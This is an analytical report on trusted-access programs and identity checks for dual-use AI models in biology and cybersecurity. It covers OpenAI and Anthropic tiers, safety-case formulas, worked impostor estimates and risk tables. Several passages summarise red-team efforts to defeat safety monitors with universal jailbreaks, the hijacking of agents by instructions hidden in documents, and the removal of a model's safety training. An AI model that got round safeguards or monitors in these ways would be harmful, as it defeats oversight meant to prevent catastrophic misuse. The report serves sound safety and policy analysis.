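Rosalind Biodefense, announced in May 2026, uses the same family of models, but OpenAI covers the cost of access and gives launch support to developers who build tools against biological threats, such as tools for detecting outbreaks early or modelling how they spread. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* invites applications from academic, nonprofit, government-affiliated and mission-driven commercial teams anywhere in the world. One of the first partners was Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA by what the sequence would do. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* lists SecureDNA, which also works on DNA screening, as another.

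Alongside the sponsorship, OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to selected public-health and biodefence agencies of the United States and its allies. Other named partners include:

- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which is studying how AI can help to design and evaluate medical countermeasures.
- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which intends to build GPT-Rosalind into a platform for screening mutant enzymes.
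- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine development and wants to have vaccines ready within 100 days of a new threat.

The Johns Hopkins project is partly meant to characterise emerging biological threats, so even the defensive route involves dual-use work. OpenAI's June 2026 action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, bars partners from using the models to design, plan, carry out or troubleshoot dangerous gain-of-function research as US policy defines it. Broadly, this means experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. OpenAI also promises that work with government partners will have a defined scope, authorised users and expert review of the scientific results.

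| | Trusted Access for Biology Research | GPT-Rosalind | Rosalind Biodefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | OpenAI's general-purpose models | Specialised models in two tiers | GPT-Rosalind |
| Who may apply | Organisations with a biology research purpose | Organisations worldwide; laboratories at US universities through an Academic Plan | Teams building defensive tools; selected government bodies have their own route |
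| Approved work | Activities in the approved application | Internal research by authorised staff | Biodefence and pandemic preparedness |
| Who pays | The customer | The customer, with free seats under the Academic Plan | OpenAI, for sponsored developers |

### What an institution has to show

For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's *Request access* lists three principles: beneficial use, sound governance and controlled access. An organisation meets the first if it does legitimate scientific research with a clear public benefit. For Trusted Access for Biology Research, the applicant's purpose must also fit its institutional mission. If a hospital asks for help with diagnostics, a reviewer can check the fit against public records of its past work. A new company can write its mission to fit its request, so the test depends on how much independent evidence the reviewer asks for.

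The governance requirements are mostly about insiders. Under both programs, OpenAI looks for ways to report misconduct, controls against misuse by staff, and a named person responsible for oversight. The terms of Trusted Access for Biology Research list examples of such controls, including regular access reviews, background checks where appropriate, and splitting sensitive duties among several people. The customer also agrees to tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected unauthorised access or misuse.

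Controlled access means that only people with an approved need can use the model and that the organisation promptly removes access for those who no longer need it. OpenAI tells administrators of Enterprise workspaces to keep GPT-Rosalind off for ordinary members and turn it on for a special role. A user with several roles gets the model if any one of them allows it, so people without an approved need can still end up with access.

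These criteria deal with staff, accounts and institutional rules. The criteria for OpenAI's older Special Access Program explicitly include biosafety, the laboratory practices that keep pathogens from infecting workers or escaping. OpenAI can ask applicants to Trusted Access for Biology Research for more documents before approval or at any time afterwards.

An organisation applies for access to GPT-Rosalind through a member with authority to represent it. This person verifies the organisation, describes the research and passes a government ID check. After the review, a verified owner or administrator accepts the terms and authorises activation. For a university laboratory under the Academic Plan, the principal investigator (the scientist in charge) or a designated lead applies. Approval does not cover colleagues in other departments just because they use the same university email domain,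 and it does not include the API. OpenAI also forbids sharing credentials or offering the model to outsiders through a product.

OpenAI cannot verify most of these assurances remotely, so it attaches legal consequences to them. False or outdated information on the Trusted Access for Biology Research form is a material breach of contract, and OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. The customer must also cover third parties' claims arising from misuse of its credentials, unless it is a government body that the law bars from doing so. These terms give a pharmaceutical company with lawyers and assets good reason to supervise its staff, but they do little to deter a shell organisation that has no assets.

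### Who gets past Anthropic's biology filter

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all questions about biology and passed them to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic accepted many false alarms so that people in other fields could use Fable 5 weeks or months earlier. The company's tests had shown that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere.

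Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. On 7 August it reported that, in its own testing, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Most of the reduction was in requests from patients, students and health workers asking about symptoms or laboratory results.

The update narrowed the safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks as a precaution. The classifier still blocks dual-use work, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. To show how closely helpful and harmful work can overlap, Anthropic cited captopril, a blood-pressure drug whose developers first had to isolate the components of snake venom that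 make blood pressure crash.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified life-science professionals access to Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. The phrase "life science professionals" does not make clear whether a scientist without an employer can apply. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, described the program as invite-only around the release of Fable 5.1 in September.

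Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. IntuitionLabs quotes Anthropic as saying that Mythos 5.1 keeps safeguards that restrict dual-use biology, so a security firm with Mythos access probably does not get the biology exemption.

Anthropic also describes this practice in a document on its AI Safety Level 3 protections, saying that it lets some users work with models whose output the classifiers do not restrict. Anthropic activated these protections in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. They are meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

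Scientists can easily confuse this with Anthropic's AI for Science program, which gives free API credits to researchers at universities and nonprofits. Anthropic says members get no exemption from its usage policy and no access to non-public models. A virologist who receives credits could still be blocked by the filter.

### Why biology programs start with the institution

The expected harm from a trusted-access program depends on how many impostors it admits, how likely each is to succeed, and how much damage a success would do. Anthropic calls the potential harm from misuse in biology catastrophic. If the typical damage were a hundred times greater than in cybersecurity, all else being equal, a biology program would have to admit one-hundredth as many impostors to carry the same risk, which it could not do by checking photo IDs alone.

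Requiring users to belong to an institution also shuts out fewer legitimate users in biology than it would in security. Many skilled security researchers work alone with a laptop, and bug bounty programs depend on them. In biology, as OpenAI points out in its June plan, useful progress requires laboratories, materials and manufacturing, which usually belong to an organisation. The rule still excludes some legitimate users, such as independent computational biologists and biosecurity analysts.

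Employers also already supervise biologists. In the United States, institutions that receive federal health-research money for work with engineered DNA must have a biosafety committee that reviews the experiments. A developer can rely on that committee to know the scientists and their projects. No equivalent body supervises bug bounty hunters, although the bounty program's rules serve some of the same purpose. But the committee reviews laboratory experiments, so it may never review the work of someone who only designs sequences with an AI model.

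Institutional checks offer the least protection against governments. US intelligence agencies judged in their 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Such a state could apply through a real research institute with scientists, a biosafety committee and a long publication record. Every document would be genuine, so the developer would have to judge the institute's connections and legal environment, as Anthropic does for organisations in its cyber program.

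The biology rules differ from the cybersecurity rules in degree. Both companies reserve their more permissive cybersecurity tiers for organisations. OpenAI limits all its biology tiers to organisations, including the first.

### Managed access to biological tools and data

All these programs cover models that large companies keep on their own servers. Scientists also use specialised biological AI tools, for example to design proteins, and often publish them for anyone to download. People can then use these tools without identity checks or monitoring.

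Carter and Butchello (2026) propose tiered access in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. They argue that managed access makes illegitimate use less likely and gives developers a basis for overseeing how people use a tool. Oversight matters when a vetted user later turns to harmful work, which initial vetting cannot predict.

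A tiered scheme has to grade both the tool and the applicant. A tool that predicts the shape of ordinary proteins needs little protection, while one that could help make a virus more dangerous would justify the kind of review that OpenAI gives applicants for GPT-Rosalind Research. OpenAI has staff, contracts and servers for this, but a university group that releases a tool would have to host it, verify strangers' institutions and keep monitoring their use without income from a commercial product. Journals and funders that expect researchers to share their software openly would also have to accept the restriction.

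GPT-Rosalind is a biological model with tiered access, but OpenAI restricts only the model. OpenAI also offers everyone a free plugin that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 public databases and biology tools. Unverified users can therefore search the same public sources as GPT-Rosalind customers, but the model they use is more likely to refuse difficult questions.

Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that an international group of more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train AI systems. Under such controls, developers would have to show a legitimate need for restricted pathogen data before training began. This could limit what a freely downloadable tool learns, which checks on its users cannot do. It would work best for unpublished data.

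OpenAI expects advanced biological abilities to keep spreading, whatever it does with its own models, and says it wants defenders to have the strongest tools before less responsible actors get similar ones. DNA screening matters to its biodefence program partly because someone who designs a dangerous sequence with an unrestricted tool may still have to order the DNA, and a company such as Fourth Eon can help the supplier stop the order.

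## How an identity check could lower risk, in theory

The cybersecurity and biology programs are both based on the assumption that a developer who knows its users can safely answer more of their requests. An identity check lowers risk if the developer would otherwise have answered a request from anyone. If it would otherwise have refused everyone, answering approved users adds some risk, and the check only keeps the increase small.

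Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes that a developer sort answers into categories, refuse the sensitive ones by default, and decide what proof unlocks each one. In his example from pathogen biology, anyone can get basic knowledge, gene-editing protocols require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. Legitimate users could unlock answers that the developer used to refuse. Attackers would find it harder to split a harmful question into innocent-looking pieces, because many of the pieces would fall into a locked category.

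Identity checks create extra trouble for honest users. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests. He does not estimate how many attackers it would stop, and he calls the framework a high-level proposal.

### Four ways a check can help

An identity check can screen out bad applicants only if it is harder for them to pass than for honest applicants. Confirming that a passport is genuine and belongs to the applicant does little to screen them out, because someone planning an attack may have a valid passport. It mainly stops people who cannot or will not apply under their own names. A check on qualifications or employment screens better, because fewer attackers have a biosafety certificate or a job at a hospital.

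Organisations can look more trustworthy than the people who run them. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (Kurz, 2026) proposes that a service should rely on an organisation's identity no more than on the identities of the people accountable for it, and should check that those people have authority to act for it. Under this rule, an entry in a company register could not make up for an unidentified director.

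Few working systems for judging legitimacy exist in biology. *BioFirewall* (2026) presents software that screens genome designs and sets access based on the design's risk and the user's verified legitimacy. However, the software relies on an outside authority to verify legitimacy and does not supply one. In July 2026, *BioTIER* noted that neighbouring fields verify users by their institution but that nobody had done this systematically for AI biosecurity.

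A check can also deter people who would pass it. Someone who has shown a passport knows that the developer can connect later requests with a name and give that name to the police. This deters only applicants who fear the consequences and believe that investigators would trace the harm back to their account. Foreign intelligence officers who are safe from arrest have little to fear, as do people using someone else's documents. Wybitul expects ordinary ID checks, which he prices at under $2 per user, to work mainly by leaving a trail for investigators and discouraging misuse. If a customer has zero data retention, the developer has a name but no stored requests to connect with it.

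Identity checks also make a ban harder to evade. A banned user who could otherwise open a new account within minutes would have to borrow, buy or forge an identity. This works only if the developer detects the misuse and recognises the same person applying again with a new document or employer.

Finally, a tier can concentrate risky use in a small group that the developer watches closely. Filters block everyone else's risky requests, so reviewers can spend their time on the members. Similarly, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says that when a biological model stays under its developer's control, monitoring turns a fixed safeguard into an ongoing one. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) also applies the idea to data, recommending that qualified researchers work with hazardous pathogen data only inside secure computing environments, where they use multi-factor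 login, sign agreements on permitted uses, and accept continuous monitoring. The benefit disappears if the developer watches members less closely because they have been approved, or if the public filters fail and the risky use happens outside the group.

### Measuring a ban in days

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of bans in the most detail and shows how a developer could estimate it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a set limit. This one covers a hypothetical AI assistant with refusal training, classifiers, bans and know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks developed to establish who their customers are. The assumed attacker has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

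One method measures safeguards by the time it takes to get round them. The developer hires a red team to try to defeat the safeguards and get answers to a set of harmful requests. Repeated bans would interrupt this work, so the developer only tells the testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. To set the penalty, a separate team tries to get past the know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The law limits what this team may do, so experts have to judge how much faster someone willing to break the law could get a new account. The size of the penalty may therefore rest more on judgement than on testing.

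The developer then estimates the expected harm per year:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t. Safeguards make the same progress take longer. Without them, an attacker who needs answers to r requests and can make Q requests a day would take r/Q days. With them, the work takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time lost to evading safeguards, including time lost to bans. The developer calculates the expected harm R with the safeguarded assistant, subtracts the harm it would expect if the assistant did not exist, and checks that the difference stays below its limit.

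To see how bans enter the formula, suppose an attacker needs 200 answers and can get 20 a day, so the work takes 10 days. The developer bans the account after every 25 answers, so the attacker needs seven replacement accounts. If each replacement takes an hour, the bans add less than a day. If each requires a new identity that takes five days to obtain, the bans add 35 days, and the work takes 45. An attacker who would give up after a month then fails, but one willing to spend two months still has enough time. Without the bans, the identity check would add only a single delay at the start.

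Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes that attempts are independent, which would be false if a trick for passing the identity check spread on a forum and helped many attackers at once. To account for sudden failures like this, the safety case simulates a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards on one day. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, and the developer has promised to respond within one month. The developer has this margin because the imagined attack takes a long time. Clymer and colleagues warn that the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests or happen quickly, and some cyberattacks meet both conditions.

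The hypothetical assistant's developer uses KYC to make any new account hard to get, so a ban shuts the attacker out completely. Someone banned from a trusted-access tier, however, loses only the tier's abilities and might return the next day as an ordinary user, unless ordinary accounts also require proof of identity.

### Identity is not intent

The main objection to this reasoning is that knowing who someone is does not reveal what they plan to do. *AI Identity* (2026) makes this point about AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. An agent with valid credentials can leave its assigned task a moment after logging in, for instance because a malicious instruction hidden in a document has changed its goals. This could happen to the agent of an approved security researcher with honest intentions.

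*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) objects to the word "verified" because to verify a claim is to confirm it after the fact, while a system that authorises an action must decide beforehand. Any judgement of intent can therefore only be an estimate. The paper recommends that systems report two results separately: a pass or fail on whether an action follows the rules, and a score, marked as uncertain, for whether it matches what the user wants. A trusted-access program could similarly record a passport's authenticity as a fact and the plausibility of the applicant's stated purpose as an estimate.

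Supporters of identity checks can reply that a record of use tied to a person gives evidence of intent that a single request cannot. An attacker can spread the pieces of a harmful question over five anonymous accounts so that each account looks innocent, but the developer can put the pieces back together if they all come from one identified person. The developer can also compare the record with the person's application. A member who applied to test a company's own web servers and then asks for help with the control systems of a foreign power station has given the developer a reason for suspicion, however the requests are worded.

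This reply holds only if the developer keeps the records, a person or system reviews them, and the verified person is the one using the model. It is also weaker against a patient insider at a genuine institution, who may ask the same questions as colleagues and take the answers elsewhere, leaving nothing unusual in the records. Because the record grows only as the person uses the model, it is more useful against a project that lasts months than against an attack that is over in an hour.

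Wybitul warns that the records also create risks of surveillance and leaks, because they link real identities to requests. Security teams' requests can describe weaknesses in their own defences, which an attacker who stole the records could exploit. Kurz adds that data-protection law may call for erasing personal information while other rules require keeping it as evidence.

### A worked example

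Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people apply to a tier and 10 of them are malicious. If the check passes 95% of the honest applicants and 20% of the malicious ones, about 9,490 honest users and 2 malicious users get in.

The share of malicious users has fallen from 1 in 1,000 applicants to about 1 in 4,750 members. The check has also turned away about 500 honest people to stop 8 malicious ones, so more than 98% of rejected applicants were honest. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that someone is malicious, and a developer has good reason to let people try again.

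Repeat attempts help malicious applicants too. If one of them can try five times, and each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of getting in at least once is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If all 10 did this, the tier would admit between 6 and 7 of them on average instead of 2. Even if a better check cut the pass rate for malicious applicants to 10%, five attempts would still succeed 41% of the time. Recognising returning applicants and limiting each to one attempt would keep the chance at 20% without any improvement in the check itself.

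The 67% figure assumes that each attempt is independent, and whether that holds depends on why malicious applicants pass. If they pass by luck, for example because a tired reviewer misses something, 67% is about right. If 2 of the 10 have excellent forged documents and the other 8 have poor ones, the same 2 pass every time and further attempts change nothing. If rejected applicants learn what went wrong and fix it, their chance rises with each attempt and the total could exceed 67%. A developer that measured only how often first attempts succeed could not tell these cases apart. Real error rates also vary with the method and the population.

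In the same example, if the prospect of leaving a record deters half of the malicious people from applying, one gets in instead of two. Suppose an automatic alarm then flags 1% of honest members and half of the malicious ones each month. The developer would have to investigate about 95 false alarms a month and would have an even chance each month of catching the one attacker. With a million unidentified users, the same alarm would flag about 10,000 honest people a month, far too many for a small team to investigate carefully.

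### Other routes to the same ability

A malicious actor could try to join the tier, defeat the filters that protect the public model, or steal an approved member's login. Suppose the chances of success are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. If these chances are independent, an actor who tries all three routes fails at every one with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36, and so succeeds by at least one with probability 0.64.

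Halving the chance of getting through the tier, from 0.2 to 0.1, lowers the total only to 59.5%. Closing the tier altogether would lower it to 55%, so in this example an identity check can remove at most nine percentage points of risk. Stronger public filters would make the check more valuable. If the chance of defeating them were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the total would start at 35%, and halving the chance of getting through the tier would lower it to 27%. A developer with weak public filters would therefore gain more by improving them first.

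The independence assumption matters here too. The table compares it with two extremes.

| Assumption about the three routes | Chance of success by some route | After halving the tier's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 59.5% |
| Everyone who can use a harder route can also use every easier one | 50% | 50% |
| Nobody can use more than one route | 80% | 70% |

If success depends only on an attacker's general skill, anyone able to deceive the identity check could also defeat the public filters, and a better check would achieve nothing in this example. If each route needs a different kind of attacker, such as a skilled forger or a skilled jailbreaker, a better check removes its full share of the risk. The truth is probably between these extremes and varies among groups of attackers.

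Treating the routes as separate numbers misses another connection between them, which is that a tier creates accounts worth stealing. In the policy memo *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that limiting powerful cyber models to selected defenders makes those defenders' access a high-value target. The security of that access depends on the developer, the contractors that support the program, and every partner organisation. Admitting more members helps more defenders, but it may also raise the 0.1 chance of theft, even if every member is honest. Attackers can also shift their effort to theft when the identity check gets harder to pass.

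Defeating a public filter may give an attacker one useful answer before the next refusal, while admission to the trusted-access tier gives steady help. If the developer withholds its strongest model from the public, an attacker can't reach that model by defeating the public filters, so the identity check protects more than the calculation suggests.

Some routes around an identity check are outside the developer's control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model anyone can download, for less than $200 in computing costs. Restricted tools may also become easier to replace. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general-purpose AI systems may increasingly approximate parts of what restricted biological tools do.

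### Whom to admit, and on what proof

These other routes are part of the argument for differential access, a strategy that policy researchers set out in 2025. If attackers will eventually get powerful cyber tools anyway, withholding them from everyone leaves defenders exposed. The aim is to give defenders a temporary advantage, and under this strategy some leakage to attackers is acceptable if defenders gain more.

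In the worked example, suppose that each honest member prevents harm b and each malicious member causes harm h. The tier does more good than harm if 9,490 × b is greater than 2 × h, so a malicious member can cause up to 4,745 times as much harm as an honest one prevents. If the developer admitted all 10,000 applicants without a check, the limit would be 999 times. The check therefore makes the tier worth opening for abilities nearly five times as dangerous, though the harm from some uses in biology might still exceed the higher limit.

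Both quantities are easy to overstate. The harm h should include only what the attacker could not have done by another route. The benefit b depends on what defenders do with the access. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that faster discovery of software flaws creates more opportunities for attackers if the organisations running the software cannot fix them. Hospitals and utilities often can't, because their systems have to run continuously.

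Differential access has three levels, and managed access through tiers is the middle one. At the other two levels, the developer promotes low-risk abilities as widely as possible and denies access to the most dangerous ones by default, admitting only a few selected defenders. The 2025 proposal suggests rating a model by its strongest cyber skill, on a scale from no skill to that of a well-resourced state. The developer then considers how well each defender can protect its access and how many other people depend on it. A supplier of widely used software would take priority over a company that defends only itself.

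Toh and Jain turn the same trade-off into a general formula. They define the permitted breadth of access as the widest at which expected risk stays below a regulator's limit. Identity checks, records and the power to revoke access all lower the risk at a given breadth, so a developer that has them may admit more people. Under their scheme, regulators would assign the tiers, unlike in existing programs. They do not estimate the risk function, so the formula gives the direction of each effect but no actual limit on access. They say that tiers do not eliminate misuse.

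Kurz would let people begin with as little as a contact address and prove more when a particular act requires it. Demanding the strongest evidence from everyone at the start collects more personal data than most uses need and excludes people who never wanted the risky functions. Under his approach, a security researcher might need no ID to review code but would need one to write an exploit. The evidence would carry over to other services, with a record of who confirmed what and when, so applicants would not have to start again each time.

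Reuse would save honest applicants a lot of trouble, but one successful forgery could give access to several programs. A ban by one developer would also have little effect at others unless the developers shared it. Kurz offers the scheme as a design for evaluation, and his paper reports no trial with real users.

How much proof a user should give also depends on how much control the developer keeps. Carter and Butchello sort biological AI tools into four levels of risk and recommend unrestricted release only for the lowest. For the others, they accept less evidence of legitimacy from people who use a tool on the developer's servers than from people who download it, because the developer can still monitor hosted use.

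In the most restrictive form of differential access, a developer could keep the model to itself and sell the results. For example, it might attack a power company's systems with the company's permission and report the weaknesses it found. The company would have no account to lend, sell or lose, but it would have to let the developer into its most sensitive systems.

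## How developers' risk assessments count identity checks

OpenAI publishes a system card for each major model, which reports the model's test results, the risks OpenAI considered and the safeguards it chose. The safeguards chapters of the cards for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra give no figure for risk credit, the amount by which identity checks lower OpenAI's estimate of the risk. In both, OpenAI names trusted access as a safeguard and acknowledges threats such as impostors and stolen accounts, but doesn't estimate how common they are. It does publish detailed figures on its filters and refusals, and some of these show how much protection it removes when it approves a user.

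### How OpenAI decides that a release is safe enough

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades models by capability. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the top level, Critical, if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Models at the next level down, High, need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

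OpenAI then has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. It writes an internal Safeguards Report, its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The public gets a summary in the system card, without the details that could help attackers.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber in August 2026, The Next Web remarked that OpenAI's framework governs capability and not "who gets the keys". That is true of the rating. OpenAI gave a High rating to both GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol, although the first answers almost all the advanced cyber requests on OpenAI's test and the second almost none. But at the next step OpenAI judges the safeguards, and it counts trusted access as one of them. Two models with the same rating can therefore depend on vetting to very different degrees. According to The Next Web, OpenAI planned to publish the system card for GPT-5.6-Cyber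 later, so the first customers had the model before the public had a summary of why its safeguards were sufficient.

### Vetting in the GPT-5.3-Codex card

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive proof that the model had High cybersecurity capability, but applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

OpenAI planned for a long campaign by a capable group, for example to spy, disrupt services or cause large-scale financial damage. It separated this threat from everyday abuse such as phishing and simple malware. It sorted risky requests into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use (such as agentic vulnerability research) and harmful actions (such as stealing credentials from someone else's system).

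Identity checks were one of four layers of safeguards, alongside refusal training, automatic monitoring and action against accounts. OpenAI gave every logged-in user the high-risk dual-use abilities by default, and only frequent users of those abilities had to verify their identity to keep them. An attacker who used them infrequently could therefore avoid the check.

This arrangement also affected who applied, because OpenAI invited people to verify when their activity already looked risky. Most were probably defenders, whose ordinary work triggers the same warnings as attacks, but the group may well have included a larger share of attackers than the general public does. A false-acceptance rate measured on typical ChatGPT customers would therefore be a poor guide to how many attackers passed verification.

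Two of the risks that OpenAI says remain after all its safeguards concern identity. The first is that some malicious actors may still gain trusted access, although OpenAI expects vetting to pose "significant obstacles" to them. The second is that its identity verification vendor could make a mistake, or a banned user could return under a new identity. OpenAI does not estimate how long such a return would take, though the value of a ban depends on it.

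Developers do report test results for the other layers. OpenAI tested its monitor for dangerous cyber conversations on deliberately difficult examples, and it caught 77.8% of the dangerous prompts and 88.8% of the dangerous answers. Only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were dangerous, though the share in ordinary traffic would differ. OpenAI accepted this because it preferred false alarms to misses. But it also relies on monitoring to catch impostors who pass the vetting, and it acknowledges that large numbers of false alarms can delay the discovery of malicious users.

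Testers also spent 3,526 hours trying to defeat the monitor. They spent 1,375 of those hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many forbidden requests without changes. They found six that worked on every test request, or one for every 229 hours. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its own in about 10 hours of manual work. That jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden cyber requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI noticed that skilled teams found jailbreaks faster, which may explain part of the difference.

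These hours are a rough measure of the effort that one way of getting around the safeguards takes. The equivalent for identity checks would be the time or money an impostor needs to get approved, which OpenAI does not give. If a skilled attacker can find a jailbreak in 10 hours, and getting approved under a false identity takes longer, the attacker has little reason to apply. Strengthening the identity check would then do less good than strengthening the monitor.

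The results came from earlier models and a monitor that OpenAI was still changing, so they don't describe the current system. OpenAI also argued that people who succeed with a jailbreak can still be detected. Impostors can be detected too, although their approved status gives them a ready explanation for suspicious requests.

### From a limited preview to a Critical model

OpenAI has also used access restrictions to delay a full release. According to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government asked OpenAI to begin with a small group of trusted partners, whose participation OpenAI had shared with the government. OpenAI planned to open the models to everyone in the following weeks. A limited preview lets the developer look for problems while few people have the model, but the access limit protects nobody after general release. A trusted-access tier, by contrast, has to keep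 working for as long as the developer offers the restricted abilities.

In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI confirmed that it had in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, making Astra the first model with that designation. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards.

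The tests behind the designation show what an impostor could gain. OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to break into a hardened web browser without giving it ideas or directions. It built a working attack in 29 hours, but the experts later found that the version it attacked lacked some of the released product's protections. After another 12 hours, it had an attack that worked on the official version. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

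OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a wider range of identity threats than the GPT-5.3-Codex card. It lists "compromised trusted identities" as a threat and notes that stolen accounts and work outside an approved scope create risk even among trusted users. The worst cases it describes include self-spreading attacks on widely used software, disruption of power grids or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars.

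OpenAI began with a limited set of organisations. It requires individual members to turn on Advanced Account Security, and is taking steps to restrict access by high-risk organisations and in high-risk jurisdictions. If OpenAI judges an account to be higher-risk, Astra refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally answer. This helps only if OpenAI recognises the risk, which it may not do when an attacker has a genuine ID and a clean history.

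### Verification as a safeguard and as a convenience

In these cards, OpenAI describes trusted access through verification as both a safeguard that reserves the most sensitive capabilities for trusted users and a better route for defenders who keep running into filters.

The evidence a developer needs depends on the role verification plays. If verification only saves defenders trouble, the public version has to be safe without it, and the developer must show separately that approved users do not add too much risk. If the release depends on verification to keep attackers from using a capability, the developer needs to know how often attackers pass. For Astra, OpenAI relies on filters and refusals to protect the public version, and on vetting, account security and monitoring to limit risk in the trusted-access tier.

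The table compares what OpenAI reports about identity checks in the two cards.

| | GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Long campaigns by capable groups | New exploits or complete attacks against hardened systems; the model's own unauthorised attacks | Novices seeking a known pathogen; preparation for experts seeking a new one |
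| Role of verification | Safeguard, and a way for frequent users to keep access | Safeguard, and a way to reduce refusals for defenders | Condition for giving organisations higher-risk answers |
| Numbers on verification | None | None, but figures on what approval unlocks | None |
| Test of the check itself | None in the safeguards chapter | None in the safeguards chapter | None in the safeguards chapter |
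| Outside testers | UK AISI on jailbreaks; the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation on capability | Irregular on capability; four private organisations on jailbreaks | SecureBio, a nonprofit, on capability and refusals |
| Who judged the safeguards sufficient | OpenAI, informed by its Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership, on the group's recommendation | OpenAI's leadership, on the group's recommendation |

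The outside testers could measure a model's abilities or the strength of its filters through an account that OpenAI set up for them. Testing the identity check would have meant applying under false pretences, which requires a different kind of agreement with the company.

### What the filters-on and filters-off results describe

OpenAI warns that the exploit results in *Path to Astra* show Astra with Daybreak Blue access, not in its default configuration. An ordinary customer would get more refusals on the same tasks.

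The system card measures the difference directly. The table shows how many tasks of two kinds the models completed with and without Daybreak Blue.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, ordinary | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a working demonstration of an exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks for security testing | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

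Daybreak Blue raised both models' completion rate to 100% for finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. On the test of advanced requests, Astra completed only 3.5% even with Blue access. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the tier helps defenders without unlocking everything else. An impostor in the tier would get a great deal of help with demonstrating flaws, but very little with the kind of work in the advanced test.

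These figures can show how good the vetting has to be. Suppose a group of malicious people want Astra to build demonstrations of exploits. As ordinary users, they would complete 2.4% of their tasks. If OpenAI admitted 2.6% of them to a tier with a 92% completion rate, those members would complete as many tasks as the whole group could outside it, because 0.026 × 92% is about 2.4%. For simulated attacks, the equivalent admission rate is 9.6%. At the 20% pass rate from the previous section's example, the admitted impostors would complete nearly eight times as many exploit demonstrations as the whole group could outside the tier.

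The calculation assumes that attackers ask for the same things as the test tasks, and that nobody jailbreaks the public version. Under these assumptions, even if the check stopped 97% of malicious applicants, the tier would more than double the number of exploit demonstrations that attackers could complete. If jailbreaks are common, attackers can already complete more tasks outside the tier, so a given number of impostors adds proportionally less. Monitoring inside the tier would also lower the harm, although the cards do not show by how much.

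The Blue results also reflect access that most Blue members did not have. At launch, OpenAI kept full production safeguards on Astra for the first organisations it admitted, and in late November Blue members without Red approval still had standard safeguards. The Blue results are therefore a better guide to what Red customers can do with Astra, though Red's looser safeguards may differ from those OpenAI tested.

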